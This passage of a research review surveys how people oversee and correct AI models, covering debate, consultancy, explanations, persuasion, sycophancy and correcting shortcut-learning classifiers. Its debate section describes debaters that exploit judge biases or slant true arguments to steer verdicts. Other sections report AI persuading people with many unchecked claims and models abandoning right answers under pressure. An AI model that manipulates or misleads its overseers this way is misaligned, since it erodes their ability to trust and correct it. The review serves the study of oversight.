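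The original theory avoided this problem by assuming the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with vastly more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a newer protocol aimed specifically at these long arguments. It works only if small errors in the probabilities of individual steps don't much change the conclusion, and many real arguments may not meet this condition.

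### When the debaters exploit the judge

A judge may also reject a good refutation. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If a doctor is convinced that a treatment works, a debater who defends it may win with weak arguments. Training would make this worse because it rewards whatever persuades the judge.

In the experiment with digits, the successful lies mostly involved a few digits, such as a 5 passed off as an 8. The debaters could reveal only the bright pixels of the digit itself, so the honest debater couldn't point to the dark gap that ruled out an 8. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment in which training through debate improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the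 model that judged them. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

Even with better judges, a debater could mislead without lying, and even when the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a correct answer usually has several true arguments in its favor. A model that rightly argues for admitting a patient could choose the arguments that also make a particular drug look good. In their mathematical model of debate, the judge tolerates small inaccuracies, so a debater can slant each statement slightly and still win. The information these slants convey can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for a consistent slant across several rounds, which would limit this strategy but not every way of steering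 the judge.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Researchers compare debate with *consultancy* to find out what the second debater adds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this test, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions before deciding. Consultancy resembles an ordinary recommendation with a rationale, plus the chance to ask follow-up questions. The judge has to think of the objections that an opponent would supply in a debate.

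The comparison favors debate in one respect. Researchers often assign the consultant the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%, while a debate always includes someone arguing for the right answer. When Carro and colleagues tested both with human judges, debate improved accuracy and consultancy did not. But a medical model that chose its own answers might be right 90% of the time, in which case a doctor who always agreed with it would be too. Adding an opponent would then help only if it persuaded the doctor to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones.

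## Do people catch more of the model's mistakes?

A doctor who rejects every recommendation catches all the model's mistakes but also rejects all its good advice. To measure both effects, researchers often have each participant judge a case alone, then judge it again after seeing the model's advice.

The informative cases are those where a person's first judgment disagreed with the model's. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two must be right. Researchers count how often people switch when the model is right (right switches) and how often they keep their judgment when they are right themselves (rightly kept judgments). Appropriate reliance requires a high score on both, because people who always follow the model get a perfect score for right switches and zero for rightly kept judgments, while people who ignore it get the reverse.

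These counts leave out cases where the person and the model start with the same wrong answer. An explanation that reminded a doctor about asthma would be useful, but it would not improve either score.

### Five ways to advise on a loan

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, used this method with 306 people. Each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on eleven facts such as income and credit history. Everyone then saw the advice of a model that was right 70% of the time.

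One group saw only the advice. A second group could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation: a SHAP chart, curves for single features, the path through a decision tree, the smallest change that would reverse the model's output, and a tool for changing the applicant's details and rerunning the model. A third group got the same explanations from a chatbot with buttons. A fourth group's chatbot also brought up the features the participant had called most important in their first judgment, an idea borrowed from Miller's evaluative AI. The fifth group could type any question to an agent built on GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and described the results in its own words.

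| | Right switches | Rightly kept judgments | Final accuracy | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 |
| Chatbot that raised the person's own criteria | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 |

All four groups with explanations kept significantly fewer of their correct judgments than the group with advice only, and users of the agent kept significantly fewer than users of the dashboard. Only users of the chatbot with buttons made significantly more correct switches than the advice-only group. The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.059), and every group was less accurate than the model alone.

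A rough calculation shows how such large changes can leave accuracy almost the same. Suppose people working alone are right about 60% of applicants, whether or not the model is right. Among 100 applicants, only the model would be right about 28 and only the person about 18. Compared with advice alone, the chatbot with buttons would lead people to switch correctly to the model's answer in 7 more cases (0.25 × 28) and to abandon their own correct judgment in 6 more (0.34 × 18). If the model were right 90% of the time, the chatbot would add 9 correct answers and lose 2. If it were right half the time, the chatbot would add 5 and lose 10. So the explanations mostly made people agree with the model, which helps only when the model is good, and did not make them much better at telling good advice from bad.

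He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand how something works much better than they do. Participants who felt they understood the model, or trusted it more, tended to rely on it more. The agent's users spent the longest on the task, yet their ranking of the most important features matched the model's SHAP ranking significantly less well than the rankings from the other groups given explanations.

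The result for the agent is less certain than the others because the researchers added that group after registering their study plan. Each participant also saw only about three wrong recommendations, so individual scores for correctly keeping one's own judgment are crude. But the drop from 0.57 to below 0.30 also appeared with the dashboard and both simpler chatbots.

All these interfaces let people change a fact about the applicant and rerun the model. This accurately shows how the change affects the model's output, but not whether the applicant will repay the loan.

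### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Clinicians are also vulnerable to bad advice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). The researchers simulated the model's advice and made a third of it wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines recommend other drugs over it for such patients.

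The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. Correct advice raised this only to 0.384, a difference that could be due to chance, and wrong advice lowered it to 0.299. They scored lowest, at 0.262, when the wrong advice came with a list of four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it, which was significantly below their score without advice.

Wrong advice with no explanation scored 0.298, which was not significantly different from the score for wrong advice with the list. The study gives good evidence that wrong advice does harm and that this kind of explanation doesn't prevent it, but only a hint that the explanation makes things worse.

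With the model's help, the clinicians averaged 0.356, the same as without it. They could have scored 0.667 by always taking the model's first choice. Bad advice lowered their accuracy, and they made little use of good advice. Their confidence hardly changed, whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

### Finding the faulty step

People do better when they can inspect the steps that lead to an answer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 university students ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten contained a planted error. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

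One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A solution is to calculate the width as 60 inches, convert it to 5 feet, do the same for the length, and multiply the two. A planted error might be converting 60 inches to 6 feet.

One group read the solution as ordinary text. The other three saw the same steps in an interactive display, either as text revealed one step at a time, as lines of simple code, or as a graph with arrows from each number to the results that depended on it. These displays also summarized the problem and gave each quantity its own color.

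| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Located the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three displays beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time between individual formats were not significant.

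Locating the faulty step is the better measure, because a student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, more than any group achieved. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test result for judging solutions, locating errors and time taken, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. But the separate comparisons with plain text have different results, and the 19-percentage-point gap between the graph and plain text is large.

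The conditions were also unusually favorable, because the participants were undergraduates who could check every step of a school mathematics problem and knew that their job was to look for mistakes.

### Debate and consultancy

The October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues tested people on questions they could not easily check. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject that most people know little about. For example, they had to choose whether the US government banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, or paid for exploratory research and then gave up on such flights as unviable.

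Participants then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the statements, and chose again. In the consultancy version, a single copy argued for one statement, which might be the false one. The researchers told everyone not to look anything up.

The study had 507 participants in five experiments, but the main comparison comes from 172 of them.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
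|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Went from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Went from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting people who started out wrong (19 of 54, or 35%, compared with 16 of 39, or 41%). But 34 of the 38 people who started out right kept their answer after a debate (89%), compared with 23 of 41 after a consultancy (56%). The second debater seems to have helped mainly by stopping people from abandoning a right answer. Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate.

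The advantage of debate is uncertain. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and chance could explain the difference between the two groups' final scores. When another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Combining judgments helped. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote, which was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

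Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. In another version, the researchers instructed the judges to start from a true or false belief about the subject. There, debate improved the accuracy of both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the latter from 50.3% to 60.1%.

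Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models could probably answer most of the questions correctly already, so debate had little to add. The results matter for the original plan to train models through debate, because training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so AI judges would have to supply many of them.

Discussion could also lead AI judges to abandon correct answers. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion made the panels more accurate.

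### Persuasion in dialogue

Consultancy's effect on confidence fits other evidence that AI is very persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

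In the first two experiments, AI moved people about 14 points further than an unrelated chat did. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

AI seems to have been more persuasive because it made more factual claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in people's views very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

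Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a doctor or loan officer who has to decide within minutes would act before it faded.

These were political opinions, which have no right answer, and the AI had instructions to persuade. A chatbot that explains a diagnosis has a different purpose, but it can make just as many claims, and its users may be no better at spotting the false ones.

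The framing of an argument can also influence people when the evidence stays the same. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks that were about equally good investments. An AI then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. When it fitted its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% otherwise. People noticed the greater influence but did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. Since no ranking was correct, the experiment doesn't show whether people catch mistakes. It does suggest that people's reported trust in a model is a poor measure of how much it sways them.

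Asking a model more questions doesn't necessarily protect people from its mistakes either. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded 77 people using a chatbot with errors planted in its replies to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. Those who let many errors through often copied whole passages or skipped the task's instructions. Some hesitated over an error, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted the error anyway. Those who let few through read the task carefully first, and worked more independently once they had checked a reply. The researchers didn't assign these habits to anyone, so the habits may reflect how careful a person already is more than they affect how many errors that person catches.

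### Reasons that a person can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer.

Their main example is a maze. A model predicts that the maze has a solution, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person can only trust the model or solve the maze. If the model also highlights a path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the person rejects the path and solves the maze without help.

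Checking has to be cheap to be worthwhile. Suppose solving a maze takes time w, checking a path takes time c, and the model's path is wrong a fraction e of the time. Someone who checks every path and solves only the mazes where the path fails spends c + ew on average. This is less than w only if

c < (1 − e)w

If a model is right 70% of the time, checking its answer saves effort when checking takes less than 70% as long as solving the maze.

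The highlighted path proves that the maze has an exit no matter how the model found the path, so Fok and Weld consider its faithfulness to the model's reasoning largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. Someone who wanted to repair the model would still need to know how it worked. The method also can't prove that a maze has no exit, because when the highlighted path is bad, another path might still lead out.

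To support the rule, they sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the answer. In all five where it did, people working with the model did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw just the model's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were known, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they count written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but not for logic problems, even though a careful reader can often test each inference in a logic problem. Pooled results across experiments are a better guide to how often people and models do well together. The rule is more convincing if it also explains newer results.

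The rule fits the loan experiment fairly well. None of the five kinds of explanation could show whether an applicant would repay, so the rule correctly predicts that the explanations would not improve accuracy much. The rule alone doesn't explain why people abandoned so many right judgments. Explaining that also requires the evidence on persuasion, because reasons that people can't check may still convince them.

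The antidepressant study is also consistent with this. A list of facts from a patient's history doesn't show that the drug will work. Jacobs and colleagues also tried explanations based on specialists' rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. A clinician can at least compare such a rule with the patient's record. Scores for wrong advice were better with these rules (0.327) than with the list of facts (0.262), but the difference was not significant.

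The experiment with worked solutions is the best evidence for the rule. All four groups had the same steps to check, and those with displays that made the steps easier to follow found more errors. But no group solved the problems themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether checking the steps was quicker than working out the answer.

Debate is harder to explain this way, since participants could not look up the debaters' claims, though they could check some from memory. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers since 1976, and anyone who remembered Concorde could see that the other side was wrong to deny that such aircraft existed. An opponent can make checking easier by showing the judge where to look. But a judge who had never heard of Concorde could only decide which side sounded more plausible, and the experiment doesn't show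 how many judges were in that position. The same doubt applies to the deliberation study, in which people accepted fewer wrong recommendations after arguing with a model about applicants, because nobody could verify who deserved admission.

People also have to use the chance to check. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims or call for more research. Participants in every group could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Most said these documents were the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong.

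But participants used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation. They went back to the documents if the explanation seemed weak or flawed, which is sensible but doesn't help when a wrong explanation reads well. The more participants trusted the AI, the more they relied on its explanations rather than the documents. So the people most likely to accept a mistake were probably the least likely to check the documents for evidence against it. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people clicked on any of a chatbot's sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

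### Proofs that a machine can check

Fok and Weld compare the highlighted path to a *certificate* in computer science, which is evidence that makes an answer quick to verify even if it was hard to find. Mathematical proofs written for a proof checker, such as the program Lean, are an extreme example. The checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If every step passes, the theorem is true, even if the proof is a million lines long and nobody understands it.

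With a proof like this, the person doesn't have to follow the reasons. The checker applies the same rules to every proof, whether or not it describes how the model found the answer or would convince a reader, so an invalid argument fails even if it is fluent.

The person still has to read the statement that the model proved. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and asks for a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The checker can't detect the omission, because the proof of the weaker statement is valid.

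Most recommendations don't have proofs of this kind. Nobody can state exact premises that prove a particular patient will survive pneumonia at home. A proof could show that a program never recommends more than a certain dose of a drug, but a doctor would still have to judge whether that limit is safe.

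## Does the model improve when people correct it?

A correction can fail to improve a model either because the method doesn't use a good correction to repair the model, or because the correction is wrong and the method applies it anyway. Many experiments test only the first possibility, because they use a program to supply corrections that are always right.

### An early result with real people

In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues tested the email program EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Participants had to teach the program to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball. One group could see which words the program relied on and change their importance. The other group used a version without explanations and could teach it only by labeling messages.

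The group with explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked. Each action they took to correct its mistakes also improved the program up to twice as much.

This is the founding result for correcting a model through its explanations. But the same group had both the explanations and the control over words, so we can't tell which of them helped. The task was also favorable, because the program was simple enough for its explanations to be exact and most people know that "puck" is a hockey word.

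### Planted cues

Researchers often test corrections to neural networks on images with a planted false cue, like the gray squares that Ross and colleagues added to pictures of digits. They know which pixels are misleading, so a program can mark them as a perfect user would. Teso and Kersting planted a similar cue in pictures of clothing, and their network classified only 48% of the test images correctly. Accuracy rose to 82% when they added one counterexample for each training image, with the misleading pixels randomized.

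*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compares six correction methods, all with simulated feedback. The table gives the accuracy of three of them on test images.

| | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the cue | 98.8% | 89.1% | not available |
| Trained with the cue, no corrections | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty for using the cue | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
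| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Reward for using the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |

The penalty and the counterexamples both removed almost all of the effect of the planted cues. The penalty needed only a few dozen marked images, considerably fewer than the counterexamples did.

Some of the skin photographs happen to show a colored patch near the lesion, a cue that researchers did not add. None of the six methods improved accuracy on this dataset. One possible reason is that the test photographs contain the same patches, so relying on them doesn't lower a model's test accuracy, as with asthma in the pneumonia records.

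The corrections did seem to make the networks rely less on the patches. With the penalty, a score for how strongly an explanation highlights the misleading region fell from 33% to 17%. But such scores depend on the explanation method. For the digits, the penalized network scored 0% by a method based on gradients, which the penalty acts on, and 32% by LIME. Accuracy had fully recovered, so LIME may have overstated how much the square still mattered. Either way, checking a repair with the same kind of explanation that guided it will give too favorable a result.

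Correcting one cue can also reveal another. After the penalty reduced the network's reliance on the patches, its explanations highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a cue the researchers had not known about.

### Advice on real data

A single tip, such as "ignore the corner", is enough to stop a model relying on a planted cue, so Lee and colleagues tested LIMEADE, their method for giving a model advice, on ordinary photographs. They trained classifiers for 20 kinds of object, such as giraffes and forks, starting with one image that contained the object and one that didn't. On average, these classifiers were right 66.8% of the time.

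Adding one more labeled image of each kind raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Using the new images to give advice about regions, such as which part showed the giraffe, raised it by 9.3 points. A program simulated the advice, partly from outlines of the objects in the photographs. The 1.1-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and a person might label several more images in the time it takes to comment on regions. When the classifiers started with ten examples, advice had no significant advantage.

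The same researchers also tested LIMEADE on 21 real users of a system that recommends computer science papers. Each person used two versions. Both let users rate papers, and one also explained each recommendation with four terms that the user could vote up or down. All 21 felt more in control with the version that gave explanations, and 17 trusted it more. They then rated new recommendations from both versions without knowing which was which. The ratings did not differ significantly, and the small difference favored the version without explanations.

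Simulations using records from 30 other users' feeds were more encouraging. The researchers trained the system with and without the votes on terms, then scored how well it ranked other papers, with 1 as a perfect score. With two rated papers, the votes raised the score from 0.884 to 0.899, about the same as with five rated papers and no votes (0.901). With ten rated papers, the votes added only 0.005. As with the photographs, advice seems to help most when the model has few examples.

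### Correcting a program by demonstration

People may have more success when their corrections change a program whose logic they can inspect. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) had 20 non-programmers teach soccer tactics to a system. The user wears a headset and acts out a move among virtual players while explaining it aloud. In one example, the user lures a defender to one side and receives the ball, then passes if the defender follows and shoots if the defender doesn't.

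A model that processes images and language turns this demonstration into a program of actions and the conditions for moving from one to the next. The system shows these decisions in a diagram and acts out the tactic while narrating it. If something is wrong, the user corrects it with another narrated demonstration.

The participants substantially refined the programs and got them to match what they intended. As with TEIRESIAS, they could see what the system had learned from a correction. Success was measured against the user's intention, which suits a coach's tactic or a personal mailbox, where the user decides what is right. But a medical model could match a doctor's intention perfectly and still be wrong about patients.

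### When the correction is wrong

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) compared good and bad teachers. The method alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, then a teacher judges whether the feature that matters has changed. In one test, the classifier was supposed to judge the brightness of a small square but had learned to use the background. If the altered image had a new background but the same square, a good teacher would say that the right answer had not changed, and the method would add the image to the training data with its original label.

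Answers from a human teacher improved the classifier, but answers from a second network, trained on data without the false cue, improved it the most. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, because the method learned from bad corrections as readily as from good ones.

Other methods are less fragile. In the *Typology* benchmark, marks in arbitrary places changed accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points with the penalty or the counterexamples, but lowered it by 37 points with another method on the clothing images. One method improved on the digits by 17.8 points with arbitrary marks and 18.2 with correct ones, which suggests that the improvement had little to do with the corrections.

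Incomplete marks often worked about as well as complete ones. Counterexamples were an exception. With incomplete marks, they improved the model by 7 points on the digits instead of 20, because the altered images still contained part of the misleading square.

Real people's mistakes are unlikely to be random. For instance, someone who sees several good explanations first might stop checking the later ones. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, looked for such order effects in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box where a model had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

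In the first experiment, the share of the model's boxes that were correct rose from 40% to 80% for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The order hardly mattered, and the participants' own boxes covered 75% or 76% of the face on average in every group. The clearest effect was on hard images where the model's box was wrong. On these, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% for the others. In the second experiment, participants believed that the model had learned from feedback between two sessions, and the order again made little difference.

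A bigger concern is that the corrections were imprecise. Participants' boxes covered 69% of the face when the model's box was wrong and 80% when it was right. This may be partly because confirming a good box takes one click, while moving a bad one takes time and care. The experiments can't show how much such errors would harm a model, because the model was fictitious and no model was trained on the corrections.

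### Can people tell whether the model has improved?

Correcting a model can also affect people's opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, report three experiments with a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. In the first, 107 people checked a face detector, and some also redrew its wrong boxes. According to the abstract, giving corrections lowered trust, but the analysis found no significant effect. The effect on people's estimates of accuracy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.050). An earlier experiment by the same team did find lower trust, and the new one reuses part of its data.

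The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants corrected the list of words behind each decision. Making these corrections had no significant effect on their trust in the program or on how accurate they thought it was.

People in all three experiments perceived changes that had not happened. From the first round to the last, their estimates of accuracy fell for the face detector and rose for the text program. Even people who had no reason to think the system was learning perceived these changes. Users of the paper recommender felt more in control without getting measurably better recommendations. A user's impression is therefore poor evidence that a correction worked, and someone has to test the model on new cases.

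### Challenging a language model

People can correct a language model by objecting in ordinary words. The model can then err by dropping a right answer or keeping a wrong one. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both errors in four small models with public weights. Each model answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Whether the answer was right or wrong, the next message was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving its final answer.

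The table compares replies of at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) with replies of up to 1,024. The first four rows use general-knowledge and academic questions, and the last uses science questions.

| Model and reply | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, long | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
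| Qwen3-8B, short | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, long | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, long | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

When the Qwen models could work through the question again, they corrected far more of their wrong answers, while the share of right answers they dropped changed much less. Random switching would not explain this, because a model that replaced every wrong answer with a guess among the other three options would correct only a third of them. The losses of 1.3 and 1.2 points could be due to chance.

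Whether the challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is that share, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it drops, the change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − ak

which is positive only if a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the challenge corrected 14.7 answers per 100 questions and spoiled 9.0. The break-even point for OLMo-2-7B was 74.2%, slightly below its initial accuracy. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose, so challenging every answer becomes a worse policy as models improve. A user who challenges only doubtful answers should do better.

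Other models are much worse at this. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two models dropped 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under pressure and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, challenging a model would lower its accuracy if it was initially right more than about a quarter of the time.

The kind of challenge matters too. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models in about 760,000 controlled trials. They ranked the models by how readily each changed its answers, first when the user asserted the opposite and then when the user challenged the answer without asserting anything. The two rankings were almost unrelated. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. A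 single rate of changed answers would not distinguish these behaviors.

The wording of a reply is also a poor guide to whether the model has accepted a correction. In long replies to the general questions, OLMo-2-7B opened with a concession such as "You're right" 80% of the time, but dropped only 19.7% of its right answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that when models disagree with users' false claims, they tend to do so indirectly and mix in some agreement. A study with 300 people suggests that such replies may leave the user's mistake uncorrected.

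### Telling a good objection from a bad one

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1. If users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones, an objection lowers the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%, and the model should keep its answer. If the user also gives a reason and the whole message is eight times as likely when the answer is wrong, the odds fall to 4 to 8, or 33%, and the model should change it. (These numbers are invented.)

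A model can respond this way only if it can assess how strong the objection is. Otherwise, training can only make it more or less likely to change its answers in general, and a model that changes its answers less often keeps more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. An objection such as "Those asthmatics survived because they went straight to intensive care" contains a claim that the model can compare with what it has learned about pneumonia, whereas "Are you sure?" gives it only its own earlier work to check.

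Lee demonstrated the trade-off by changing the activations of Qwen3-4B to make it stick to its answers. In a version of the test that allowed no reasoning before the final answer, the change reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero. But it also reduced the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, which left overall accuracy unchanged. Applying the change only when a separate predictor judged the first answer to be right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, while a perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9 points.

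In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared how four small models responded to pressure without evidence and to evidence. When the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, the models abandoned 17% to 74% of their right answers. When the user instead supplied a reference note supporting the right answer, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones.

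The researchers then trained the models on examples of better and worse replies. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained to resist pressure on a fact-checking task, the share of right answers it abandoned fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected from evidence also fell by about 50 points. After training to accept evidence on math problems, it corrected 15 points more of its wrong answers but also abandoned 12 points more of its right ones. Training on both goals together still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task. An analysis of the models' internals found that many of the same components drive both behaviors, which may explain the trade-off.

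How a model is trained affects how often it accepts correct suggestions from users. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which a simulated user suggested the right answer to a model that had been wrong, adding "I am not sure". Models trained simply to resist users' suggestions accepted 27% to 47% of these corrections. Models trained with SMART, a method that trains the model's reasoning, accepted 65% to 80% and still resisted false suggestions well.

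Step-by-step reasoning was not enough by itself. One model asked to reason this way accepted 75% of the good corrections but also accepted false ones too readily, because it tended to produce reasons for whatever the user had suggested. Extra reasoning did help in Lee's experiment, where the user never proposed an alternative answer for the model to justify.

The hardest case is a convincing but false reason, such as a doctor's confident but mistaken explanation, and neither test shows whether the model would reject one. Ma and colleagues used reference notes as evidence, and these always supported the right answer, so a model that copied every note would have corrected all its mistakes. The users in the SMART test gave no reasons.

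### Does the correction last?

The experiments in which people challenge a model's answers measure its next reply, but a lasting correction would have to change its answers in later conversations. Corrections persist in EluciDebug and the paper recommender because each one changes the model.

A conversation with a language model doesn't change the model, so current products mostly store corrections as text. ChatGPT and similar assistants can save notes about a user and add them to the prompt in later conversations. Coding agents often read a file of standing instructions before they start work. An organization can also keep corrections in documents that the model searches before it answers.

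Stored text is easy to read, edit and delete, but the system has to retrieve it each time, and the model has to follow it. How the text is presented may affect whether the model follows it. Ma and colleagues found that models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers when given reference notes, but between 40% and 56% when the same notes were presented as the user's own opinion. A mistaken note could also mislead the model in every later conversation that uses it.

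Saved notes also usually apply only to the person or organization that made them. A doctor's note about asthma would not help patients at another hospital. A company can spread corrections by training a later model on users' conversations and ratings, which changes the weights for everyone. But training mixes the doctor's correction with many other people's, including bad ones, and the doctor has no direct way to see whether it had any effect.

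## Do person and model together beat the model alone?

A hospital that gives its doctors a model could compare their decisions with those they would have made without it, or with those the model would have made by itself. Person and model together show *augmentation* if they do better than the person alone, and *synergy* if they do better than either alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with an experiment in which people did several tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

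| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Both tasks show augmentation, but only the birds show synergy. For the hotel reviews, leaving people out would have raised accuracy by four points.

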